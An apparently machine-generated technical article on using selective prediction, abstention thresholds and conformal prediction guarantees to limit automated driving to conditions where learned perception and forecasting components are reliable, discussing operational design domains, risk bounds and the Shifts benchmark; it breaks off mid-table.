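# Selective prediction and conformal guarantees for limiting automated driving to reliable conditions

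## Operating domains, abstention and conformal prediction: the basic ideas

An automated driving system does the whole job of driving, including steering, braking and watching the road, but only in conditions its engineers designed it for. Much of the system consists of learned components, such as a detector that finds pedestrians and vehicles in camera images or laser scans, and a forecaster that predicts where they will be a few seconds later. These components make more errors in some conditions than in others.

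Selective prediction and conformal prediction are statistical methods for dealing with those errors. Selective prediction withholds a model's output when an error is likely. Conformal prediction surrounds the output with a set, such as a disc on the road surface, and uses past errors to make the set large enough to contain the true value at a chosen rate. Both methods use a record of errors to set a rule for when a vehicle may act on a model's output.

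### The operational design domain

Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines it as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on specified roads.

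A second standard supplies the words for writing such a list. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, sorts the attributes of an ODD under three headings:

- scenery elements, which stay in place: road types, junctions, lane markings, signs, tunnels and bridges;
- environmental conditions: weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity;
- dynamic elements: other traffic and the vehicle itself.

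If a developer lists a broad attribute in an operational design domain (ODD), everything under it counts as included, so the ODD of a system that can handle only light rain needs to state the limit (less than 2.5 mm per hour). Entries can also depend on one another. For example, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only at 40 km/h in rain.

In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) writes each entry in the list as a logical statement with an attribute, a comparison and a value, such as road type = motorway, pedestrians present = false or speed < 60 km/h. Each statement is either true or false at a given time and place, and the ODD is the part of the driving environment that satisfies the specification. A monitor in the vehicle can check whether the specification is satisfied if it can sense the attributes.

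Defining an ODD does not give an error rate. Within an ODD of "daylight, dry, under 60 km/h", a camera detector might find nearly every pedestrian at noon with the sun behind the car, but miss many when low sun shines into the lens, when a person in a dark coat stands in front of a dark hedge, or when a parked van hides half of a child. Engineers could add sun angle, clothing and occlusion to the definition, but they would have to keep adding conditions for as long as they found new failures. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in a vehicle's operating environment. An ODD can also be too strict. If the detector works well in drizzle, a vehicle restricted to dry roads will stop unnecessarily.

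An ODD describes what a system is designed for, whereas reliability is measured on a trained model and a population of inputs. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey of conformal methods for autonomous systems, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of learned components to the difficulty of the optimisation problem in training, differences between the training data and the world, and a lack of robustness in the models. A taxonomy of roads and weather captures these causes at best indirectly. The ISO taxonomy also gives all its attributes equal importance and leaves test procedures and monitoring requirements to other documents.

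A list of operating conditions does not fully determine when a system can keep driving, as an example in the SAE definition shows. A highway system that requires clearly visible lane lines continues through a short stretch where they have faded, using a digital map and the vehicle ahead, but asks the human to take over when a later stretch lasts too long. The vehicle therefore needs some way to judge how long is too long. Guidance from the University of York adds that developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions may have to restrict them further. To choose the restriction, they need to know under which conditions the system makes errors.

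### Selective prediction

Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes a selective model as a pair of functions. The predictor $f$ maps an input $x$, say a camera image, to an output $f(x)$. The selector $g$ maps the same input to 1 or 0. If $g(x) = 1$, the vehicle acts on $f(x)$. If $g(x) = 0$, the model abstains and a fallback takes over. Most selectors compare a confidence score with a threshold. For a classifier, the simplest score is the probability it assigns to its top label.

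Two numbers describe the pair. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs on which the model does not abstain, and the selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone:

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}$$

Here $X$ is a random input, $Y$ is its true outcome and $\ell$ is the loss, which for a classifier is usually 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Coverage and selective risk mean little on their own, because a detector that accepts one image in a thousand can have a selective risk close to zero and still be useless for driving. Both are also averages over a population of inputs, so a selective risk measured in one city's traffic may not hold in another's.

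In 1957, Chow gave a rule for setting the threshold when an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an abstention has a fixed loss $c$. If the top label has probability $p$ of being right, acting on it has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so the model should act when $p \ge 1 - c$. For $c = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.9. The rule assumes that $p$ is the true probability, but a neural network's confidence often differs from it. Rabanser notes that the top-label score tends to be too high on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs.

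A fixed cost $c$ is also a strong simplification for a car. SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the fallback is to ask a human, who must be ready, to take over. At Level 4, the system itself must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that may be on the hard shoulder or in the vehicle's current lane. The value of $c$ for that stop depends on the road. Sometimes the fallback only causes a delay. In another SAE example, a driverless vehicle stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a remote assistant sees on the camera that it is an empty bag.

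The table illustrates the trade-off with ten invented examples, image regions that a classifier has labelled "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian". The regions are sorted by confidence, and each row gives the acceptance rate and selective risk when the threshold is just low enough to accept that region.

| Confidence | Label correct? | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
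| 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | no | 50% | 20% |
| 0.84 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.77 | yes | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 0.61 | yes | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | no | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the third gives the risk-coverage curve. The selective risk is zero up to an acceptance rate of 40%, rises to 20% when the first error is accepted, falls to 14% after two more correct answers are accepted, and ends at 30%, the classifier's error rate when it never abstains. A stricter threshold therefore does not always lower the risk. Raising it from 0.77 to 0.90 rejects two correct answers but still accepts the error, so the selective risk rises from 14% to 20%.

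With a perfect ordering, the three errors would have the three lowest scores, so the curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then rise through 12.5% and 22% to the same 30% error. Rabanser calls the distance between the actual curve and this ideal the selective classification gap, and shows that part of it comes from ranking errors. Recalibration that rescales the confidence scores but preserves their order cannot remove that part. For example, correcting a score of 0.90 to a more accurate 0.75 leaves the curve unchanged if the other scores are also lowered and the order stays the same.

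Ten examples are also far too few for setting a threshold. The zero risk at 40% coverage is based on four correct answers, and a classifier that is wrong half the time has a one in sixteen chance of getting four in a row right.

In the selective-prediction literature, "coverage" means the acceptance rate, which gives the curve its name. In the conformal literature, it means the probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome. Below, "coverage" has the conformal meaning except in the curve's name.

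### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction keeps the model's output and adds a margin to it. The field began with work by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed the widely used split version in 2002. In this version, the developer trains the model on one part of the labelled data and holds out the rest as calibration data. A model's errors are usually smaller on its training examples than on new data, so a margin based on them would be too tight.

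Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure in four steps, here with $n$ calibration examples and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$:

1. Fit the predictor $f$ on the training part.
2. Compute a score for each calibration example that is large when the prediction is bad. For a numerical prediction the usual score is the absolute error $|y - f(x)|$.
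3. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
4. For a new input, return the set of all outcomes whose score would be at most $q$.

Suppose a forecaster predicts where the car ahead will be in three seconds, and the score is the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions. With 99 calibration errors and a coverage target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 2.4 metres, the prediction set for every future forecast is a disc of radius 2.4 metres around the predicted point.

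This works because of how the errors rank. The new forecast's error, which is still unknown, and the 99 calibration errors make 100 errors in total. If the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration situations, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest (ignoring ties). The new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error exactly when it ranks among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has a probability of 90%.

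The argument also explains the $n+1$ in the formula. With ten calibration errors, a 90% target requires the largest of the ten. The ninth smallest covers nine of the ten, but a new error has eleven possible ranks and falls within the ninth smallest with probability 9/11, about 82%. Lindemann and colleagues also state that, for scores without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$, which is one percentage point for 99 examples.

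The guarantee holds however good or bad the forecaster is. A poor forecaster has large calibration errors and so gets a large disc, but its coverage is still at least 90%. This makes the method very attractive for learned components, which are hard to analyse directly. However, the guarantee is limited because it doesn't bound how far the actual position can fall outside the disc. The nine errors beyond the 90th don't affect the radius, which would be the same whether the worst forecast was off by 5 metres or by 50.

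High targets need a lot of data. If the position in step 3 is greater than $n$, the only valid radius is infinite. A finite radius requires at least 9 calibration examples for a target of 90%, 99 for 99%, and 9,999 for 99.99%. At these minimums, the radius is the largest error in the sample.

The 90% probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. A team that happens to collect 99 easy situations will compute too small a radius, and its vehicles will keep using it. If the errors are independent and have no ties, the coverage for a particular set of 99 follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a true coverage of 86% or 87% would be unremarkable.

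Developers can choose any score in step 2, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in the procedure. If the score is plain distance, a parked car and a cyclist approaching a junction get discs of the same size. The forecaster could also output an estimate $s(x)$ of its typical error, and the score could then be the actual error divided by $s(x)$. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8, a forecast with $s(x)$ = 0.5 metres gets a radius of 0.9 metres, and one with $s(x)$ = 3 metres gets 5.4 metres. The rank argument holds for these ratios as it does for distances.

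### Exchangeability

The assumption that "nothing marks it out from the others" is called exchangeability. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws. For example, scenes drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive are exchangeable, even though each draw changes what remains.

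The guarantee extends from the calibration sample to the road because the data are assumed to be exchangeable, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains. Driving data can easily violate this assumption. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from a ten-second clip show nearly the same scene, so a new frame from another street is not exchangeable with them. Summer calibration drives and a January test drive are not exchangeable either. Such a difference between the calibration population and the road is a distribution shift, and it removes the guarantee unless the method corrects for it.

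### Marginal and conditional coverage

Even without any shift, the guarantee concerns an average. Marginal coverage is the probability that the set contains the truth when the input is a random draw from the whole population:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Conditional coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true value within a group of inputs, such as all situations with snow, or in its strongest form at a single input. A procedure can reach its target for marginal coverage, which averages over all inputs, and still fall far short within a group.

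Say that 95% of a vehicle's driving is in clear weather and 5% is in snow, and that the prediction sets contain the truth in 98% of the clear situations and in 38% of the snowy ones. The marginal coverage is

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.38 = 0.931 + 0.019 = 0.95$$

A 95% coverage guarantee can hold exactly even when prediction sets miss far more often in snow than in clear weather. For example, if 950 of 1,000 situations are clear and produce 19 misses, while the other 50 are snowy and produce 31, more than half of the misses come from 5% of the driving. The misses also cluster in time because snow lasts for hours, so a passenger who sets out in a snowstorm faces a 62% miss rate for the whole trip. If snow made up half of the driving, as it might in a northern winter, overall coverage would be 68% at the same miss rates.

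*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) describes the same pattern in general terms, where coverage is above the target on "easy" inputs and may be much lower on "hard" ones. Developers can aim for coverage within groups they name in advance if they have enough calibration data from each, but no method can guarantee coverage at every input without further assumptions.

### Three ways to state where a model is reliable

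A rule can let a vehicle act on a learned component's output when a named condition holds, when the input is accepted, or when the prediction set is small enough to act on.

A named condition, such as "no snow", is an entry in the ODD. An operator or regulator can understand it and check it before the trip starts, and engineers can measure coverage within it. In the example above, excluding snow raises coverage from 95% to 98% and rules out 5% of the driving. But a named condition is coarse. Excluding snow still allows everything that happens in clear weather, including the pedestrian against the low sun.

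Accepting or rejecting each input separately can catch that scene if the detector's confidence drops when the sun hits the lens. But the decision comes when the vehicle is already moving and needs a fallback, and no one can say beforehand whether a given trip will be completed. The method also depends on how well the scores rank correct predictions above errors, so it still accepts an overconfident error like the one at 0.90 in the table.

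The size of a prediction set is in units that a motion planner can use. A disc with a radius of 0.9 metres around a forecast position may leave room to pass, while one of 5.4 metres can block both lanes. Rabanser describes a rule that combines abstention with conformal prediction by treating any set above a size limit as an abstention. If the score is plain distance, the rule cannot distinguish between inputs, because every disc has the same radius and the vehicle either always acts or never does. If the score adapts to the input, set sizes can vary, but coverage over all inputs does not guarantee the same coverage for inputs with small sets. Suppose that the sets contain the truth in 900 of 1,000 situations and that the vehicle acts only on the 500 with the smallest sets. If the forecaster is overconfident, all 100 misses may fall among those 500, and coverage where the vehicle acts is then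 80%.

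## Choosing an abstention threshold with a certified error rate

Under Chow's rule, a model abstains whenever acting has a higher expected loss than abstaining. The condition $p \ge 1 - c$ is the special case in which every error has a loss of 1, but some driving errors are much worse than others. Suppose the loss is 100 for missing a pedestrian, 1 for braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, and 0.5 for requesting remote help. If an image region contains a pedestrian with probability $p$, the expected loss is $100p$ for the label "not pedestrian" and $1 - p$ for the label "pedestrian". Both exceed 0.5 when $p$ is between 0.5% and 50%, so the model should abstain in that range.

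Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with equal error costs and an abstention cost of 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the top label's probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Estimation errors matter when they move a probability across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

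A developer may also be unable to name the costs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives disengaging an autopilot as an example of a decision whose costs are hard to set. Its method instead fixes a target for the selective risk and accepts as many inputs as the target allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy has the same form whether the developer fixes the cost of abstention, the selective risk or the acceptance rate. In each case, the strategy accepts an input when its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects it when the loss is above, and only the threshold differs. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, so in practice the developer has to find the threshold from data.

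### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ calibration examples, a target error rate and a tolerated probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. It then searches for a threshold:

1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence.
2. Try the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the accepted examples, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
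3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate of accepted inputs.
4. If $b$ is below the target, move to a lower threshold, which accepts more. Otherwise move to a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.

With 4,000 calibration images the search takes 12 steps, because $\log_2 4000$ is just under 12. The bound in step 3 is the solution $b$ of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

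The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ independent trials if the true error rate is $b$. The solution is therefore the error rate at which a result at least this good would occur by chance with probability $\delta$. Statisticians call it the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound.

Suppose a threshold accepts 3,000 of the 4,000 images and the classifier labels all 3,000 correctly. With $k = 0$, the equation at 95% confidence becomes $(1-b)^{3000} = 0.05$, so $b$ is 0.0998%. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1% would get 3,000 images in a row right about one time in twenty. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard but cruder bound that ignores how rare the errors are, gives a much weaker result of 2.2% from the same data.

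A few errors move the bound a lot:

| Errors in 3,000 accepted images | Observed error rate | Bound for one threshold fixed in advance | Bound after dividing $\delta$ by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.37% |

The last column corrects for searching over several thresholds. Each threshold tried is another chance for a lucky sample to make the error rate look lower than it is, so Geifman and El-Yaniv compute every bound with $\delta/12$ in place of $\delta$. The probability that any of the twelve bounds fails is then at most 5%.

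The weak point of that correction is that the search picks each new threshold after looking at the errors at the previous one, while the proof applies the binomial bound as if the thresholds were fixed beforehand. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner procedure. The developer lists the candidate thresholds before seeing the calibration data, then either divides $\delta$ by the length of the list or tests the candidates in a fixed order, say from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. Testing in a fixed order needs no division, so a threshold with three errors in 3,000 keeps its bound of 0.26%, provided that every stricter candidate has also passed. The first candidate can't be too strict, because for a target of 0.3%, even an error-free threshold must accept about 1,000 images to pass. If the first candidate accepts only 100, testing stops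 there and no threshold is certified.

The choice of correction can determine whether any threshold qualifies. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), which concerns language models, compares the two corrections on 300 calibration samples. At the main target, dividing $\delta$ certified no answering policy on any of the samples. Testing in a fixed order certified a policy on 23 samples with one order and 22 with another, both under 8% of the total.

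### What the bound assumes about the images

The binomial formula requires independent examples. In the language-model data, each problem had an average of 4.74 answers, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45, so a second answer to one problem added much less information than an answer to a new one. The remedy was to keep one answer per problem and average the bound over many random choices of that answer.

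Frames from one drive are related in the same way. If the 3,000 error-free images are 30 frames from each of 100 drives, keeping one frame per drive leaves 100 examples, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. The true figure may lie between the two, but only the 3% bound is proven.

Even 0.1% is a loose limit for a vehicle. At that error rate, a detector that processes ten images a second could make about six errors in ten minutes. The bound shrinks only in proportion to the size of the error-free sample, so certifying 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent images without an error, and certifying one in a million takes about three million.

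The 95% refers to the draw of the calibration images, so one developer in twenty may get a sample that makes the classifier look better than it is. The 0.1% is a limit on the selective risk, which is an average over accepted inputs.

### Results on photographs

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They set thresholds on half of the held-out images (about 5,000 for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet) and measured errors on the other half, with $\delta$ = 0.1%. They used the probability of the top label as the confidence score, and also tried a score based on how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. On ImageNet, at an acceptance rate of 60%, the error rate among accepted images was 10% with the first score and over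 20% with the second.

| Task | Target error | Acceptance rate in test | Error in test | Printed bound | Bound from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% | 1.97% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% | 1.99% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% | 2.00% | 2.3% |

The last column comes from solving the equation with the published counts and $\delta$ divided by the number of search steps. Every result exceeds both the printed bound and the target. Without the correction for the search, the CIFAR-10 result would still be about 1.3%. The error on the test halves did stay below the printed bound in all 38 settings that Geifman and El-Yaniv report. But by their own formula, the often-quoted guarantee of 2% error on ImageNet with 99.9% confidence should be about 2.3%.

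The classifier also refused far more images than it needed to. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a model with overall error rate $\mu$ must refuse at least a share $(\mu - \alpha)/(1 - \alpha)$ of its inputs to reach an error rate of $\alpha$, whatever the method. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 6.46%, so with a perfect confidence score it could have reached 1% by refusing 5.5% of the images, all of them errors. With its actual score, it refused 21.4%, about four times as many, and had labelled most of those images correctly.

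*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026) uses a related rule to certify a model that recognises objects in 3D point clouds, the kind of data a vehicle's laser scanner produces. On 1,232 samples, at an acceptance rate of 74.6%, the observed error was 2.1% and the certified bound was 4.8%. Requiring stronger evidence before the model answered lowered the observed error from 3.4% to 0.9%, but with a sample of this size the bound fell only from 5.0% to 3.5%.

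A system that almost never answers can satisfy a low bound on errors. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore certify a minimum acceptance rate together with the selective risk, and their procedure returns "infeasible" if no threshold meets both. The acceptance rate is easier to estimate than the risk. If a threshold accepts 3,000 of 4,000 images, the binomial bound puts the true acceptance rate above about 74% at 95% confidence. Their experiments use ImageNet and two collections of everyday scenes, COCO and ADE20K. The method certified acceptance rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a simpler bound did on COCO, but the simpler bound did better on ADE20K. Yu and Liu do not claim that their guarantees hold under distribution shift.

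### Two thresholds for autonomous perception

*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi et al., 2025) combines conformal prediction sets with abstention in a method intended for autonomous vehicles. Each label's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns it, so unlikely labels score high. A first threshold, set by split conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target, determines which labels enter the prediction set. A second threshold determines when the model abstains.

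The second threshold carries no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues choose it to maximise the difference between the share of unreliable inputs that the model refuses and the share of reliable inputs that it refuses by mistake. These rates don't determine how often the accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose a threshold refuses 90% of the inputs the classifier would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right. If the classifier would get 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong in clear weather, the model accepts 10 errors and 810 correct answers, for a selective risk of 1.2%. If it would get 500 of 1,000 wrong in fog, the model accepts 50 errors and 450 correct answers, and the selective risk rises to 10%, even though both refusal rates are unchanged.

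Kumar and colleagues run experiments on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ModelNet40, adding rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity. The data include no road scenes, and ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of single objects, stands in for laser-scanner data.

| Dataset | Acceptance rate, lowest to highest | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 42% to 80% | 77% (heaviest motion blur) |
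| ImageNet | 37% to 51% | 80% (heaviest snow) |
| ModelNet40 | 54% to 87% | 70% (heaviest fog) |

The abstract reports coverage above 90%, and above 84.5% for the laser-scanner data, but the detailed results include the much lower values in the table. Such shortfalls are expected when the test images no longer resemble the calibration images. Kumar and colleagues report no error rate for accepted inputs. Their main measure of abstention, which reaches 0.995 out of 1, is the probability that an unreliable input gets a worse score than a reliable one. Like the two rates above, it does not determine the selective risk.

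### Coverage among accepted inputs

A scheme of this kind calibrates its prediction sets on all inputs but acts on only some of them, and coverage on those can be well below the target. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a case from drug discovery in which researchers looked only at compounds whose prediction set contained only the label "active". The sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the selected sets were wrong.

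The rank argument behind conformal prediction fails here because the new input has passed an acceptance test that many of the calibration inputs would have failed. If the test is more likely to accept inputs on which the model is overconfident, the new error will tend to rank high among the calibration errors.

Jin and Ren fix this by comparing the accepted input only with calibration inputs that would have been accepted in its place. Their general method swaps the new input with each calibration input in turn, reruns the selection rule and keeps the calibration inputs that pass. For a simple cut-off on a confidence score, this means discarding the calibration inputs that fail the cut-off and computing the conformal threshold from the rest. The resulting prediction sets contain the truth at the chosen rate among accepted inputs, a property called selection-conditional coverage.

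The position forecaster from the previous section shows the effect. Its score is the actual error divided by the estimated typical error $s(x)$, and the 90% threshold over all situations is 1.8. Suppose there are 999 calibration situations and the vehicle acts only when $s(x)$ is at most 0.5 metres, which holds in 499 of them. The new threshold is the 450th smallest score among those 499. If the forecaster is overconfident when $s(x)$ is small, the new threshold might be 3.0, and the radius of the disc for a forecast with $s(x)$ = 0.5 metres would grow from 0.9 to 1.5 metres.

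The recalibrated disc may be too large to fit through the gap that made the forecast worth acting on. If the vehicle then rejects discs larger than 1 metre, the selection rule has changed, and calibration must be repeated on inputs that pass the new rule. A 99% target needs at least 99 calibration inputs that pass the selection, so a rule that accepts one situation in ten needs about a thousand inputs in all. The recalibrated coverage is still an average over accepted inputs, so it can be below the target for a group such as accepted situations in snow.

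*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) builds this repair into a full procedure. The procedure first sets a threshold that accepts a chosen share of inputs. It then uses only the accepted calibration examples to compute a second threshold, which sets the size of the prediction sets so that their average loss stays below a target. This second step uses conformal risk control, which bounds an expected loss instead of the miss rate used in ordinary conformal prediction.

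The first of two versions sets the acceptance threshold using the new input together with the calibration inputs, so the rule treats them all alike and they remain exchangeable after selection. This requires a new computation for every input, which is awkward in a moving car. The second version computes both thresholds once and reuses them. It adds safety margins for the sampling error in the acceptance rate and in the loss, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the calibration data. Xu and colleagues also describe a search for thresholds that give smaller sets, but they state that their main theorem doesn't cover the thresholds it finds.

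They tested both on CIFAR-10 and on about 35,000 retinal photographs that clinicians had graded for diabetic eye disease, again with no road scenes. With a target acceptance rate of 70% and a target loss of 10%, the reusable version's measured loss averaged about 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and 9.3% on the retinas over 100 repetitions. The accepted sets contained about 2.5 of the ten CIFAR labels and 2.6 of the five disease grades, and a planner could do little with a set that covers half of the possible answers.

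The CIFAR-10 figure seems inconsistent with the published rule. With 10,000 calibration images and a 5% probability of failure, the two safety margins would keep the loss among accepted calibration images at or below about 7.7%, so the experiments probably used smaller margins than the formula requires. Xu and colleagues offer no guarantee for rejected inputs and leave those decisions to a fallback such as human review.

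### Whether the accepted inputs form an operating domain

A set of accepted inputs looks like a better operational design domain (ODD) than a list of roads and weather because it has a certified error rate. A developer might therefore be tempted to state the domain as "wherever the model accepts".

However, that boundary depends on the model's own score, so it moves whenever the developer retrains the model. Any new network or threshold therefore needs a new certificate for its accepted set. By contrast, a condition such as "daylight, dry, under 60 km/h" keeps its meaning after a software update, and an inspector can check it without running the software.

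No one can tell from a map or a weather report before a trip which inputs the model will accept, and even a high acceptance rate can allow frequent or dangerous interruptions. A model that makes one decision per second and accepts 99% of them refuses once every 100 seconds on average, which at 50 km/h is once every 1.4 kilometres. If the refusals cluster in one tunnel, the vehicle may drive for an hour without trouble and then stop where stopping is dangerous.

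The accepted set also contains the model's confident errors, here three in 3,000 images, and the 0.26% bound on the error rate doesn't show which conditions they occur in. Suppose 30 of those images show cyclists at dusk and all three errors are among them. The observed error rate for cyclists at dusk is then 10%, but the bound is still 0.26%, as it would be if the errors were spread evenly.

Using the width of a prediction interval as the score can make this worse. Rubi and Katz (2026) tested width on 18 tabular datasets in *Selective Prediction Intervals*. Width was a good guide to large errors in the point estimate, but it did worse than chance at identifying intervals that missed the true value. A randomly chosen miss had a wider interval than a randomly chosen success only 38% of the time. A rule that abstains on wide intervals would thus tend to reject intervals that contain the truth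 and keep narrow ones that don't. Rubi and Katz instead train an acceptance rule jointly with the intervals, and it did better than width on all 18 datasets by a score that penalises both misses and width. None of the datasets concerns driving, but a planner that acts on small prediction sets uses the same kind of width-based rule.

Bad weather can make a model accept more inputs when it should accept fewer. In Kumar and colleagues' results for ModelNet40, coverage of the prediction sets fell from 81% to 70% between the second-heaviest and heaviest fog, yet the share of refused inputs also fell, from 37.5% to 24.5%. A rule against driving in heavy fog would have kept the vehicle parked.

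The confidence score is more useful within an operational design domain (ODD) than as a replacement for it. The ODD's listed conditions define the population from which the developer draws calibration data. The threshold then excludes difficult inputs from that population, with a bound on the error rate among the inputs it accepts. That bound is of little use unless the calibration drives are numerous, independent of one another and typical of the listed conditions.

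## Abstaining on motion forecasts in new cities and bad weather

In 2021, the technology company Yandex released recordings from its self-driving cars to test how abstention performs when a vehicle leaves the conditions covered by its training data. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) describes the recordings and the first results. The task is to forecast where nearby vehicles will drive in the next five seconds, so the planner can avoid them. Each forecast comes with a confidence score. When the score is low, the vehicle can drive more cautiously or ask a remote operator for help.

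### The held-out cities and weather

The collection contains 600,000 ten-second scenes from six places. In each scene, the car's sensors record the positions of vehicles and pedestrians five times a second. The model receives the first five seconds and a detailed road map, and its forecast is compared with the 25 positions recorded in the last five seconds.

All 388,406 training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The final test has 26,865 more scenes of that kind (the matched condition) and 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some of them in rain, sleet or snow (the shifted condition). Scenes from three other places are used for development. Malinin and colleagues left out Moscow's wet and snowy scenes, so a higher error in the shifted condition could be due to the city, the weather or both.

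The average errors don't represent ordinary driving, because Yandex deliberately picked more scenes in which its forecaster made mistakes and removed scenes with failures in the onboard systems. The scoring also excludes any vehicle that the sensors stopped detecting during the last five seconds.

### One confidence score from five networks

Malinin and colleagues tested two forecasters, which both read the scene as a bird's-eye image covering 128 by 128 metres. One is a recurrent network trained to imitate recorded paths, a method called behavioural cloning. The other, a deep imitative model, represents the probabilities of possible paths with a different kind of network. To get a confidence score, they trained the same network five times from different random starting points and combined the results:

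1. Each network proposes ten paths for the vehicle, which makes 50 in all.
2. Every network computes the log-probability of every path.
3. The average of a path's five log-probabilities is its score.
4. The five paths with the best scores become the forecast. The average of their scores is the confidence in the forecast as a whole.

Disagreement among the networks lowers the confidence. A path scores −2 if all five networks give it a log-probability of −2, but −10 if one network gives it −2 and the other four give it −12.

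The score applies to the forecast for one vehicle, and a training scene has 14 or 15 forecast vehicles on average. If refusals were random, refusing 5% of forecasts would therefore leave about half of all scenes with at least one refused forecast.

### Error-retention curves

The benchmark's main error measure is based on the probability the forecast assigns to the true path. For a single-path forecast, it equals half the sum of the squared distances, in metres, over the 25 positions. A path that is 1 metre off throughout has an error of 12.5, and one that is 4 metres off throughout has an error of 200. Malinin and colleagues introduced this measure because average distance can give a bad forecast a good score. At a T-junction, for example, it can favour a path straight ahead, between the two turns the driver might make.

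An error-retention curve shows how the mean error falls as the model abstains more often. It starts with all forecasts, then replaces them with the true paths one by one, starting with the least confident. A replaced forecast has zero error but still counts in the average, so the height of the curve is the acceptance rate times the selective risk. A smaller area under the curve is better. If the confidence score carries no information about the error, the curve is on average a straight line, and the area is half the mean error with no abstention.

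The replacement represents a human who supplies the right answer. This is unrealistic for driving, because no remote operator knows where another driver will be in five seconds. A real abstention leaves the planner without a forecast, but abstentions add no error to the curve.

The area can fall for two reasons, as four invented forecasts show:

| Case | Errors, from most to least confident | Mean error | Area | Area with a useless score |
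|---|---|---|---|---|
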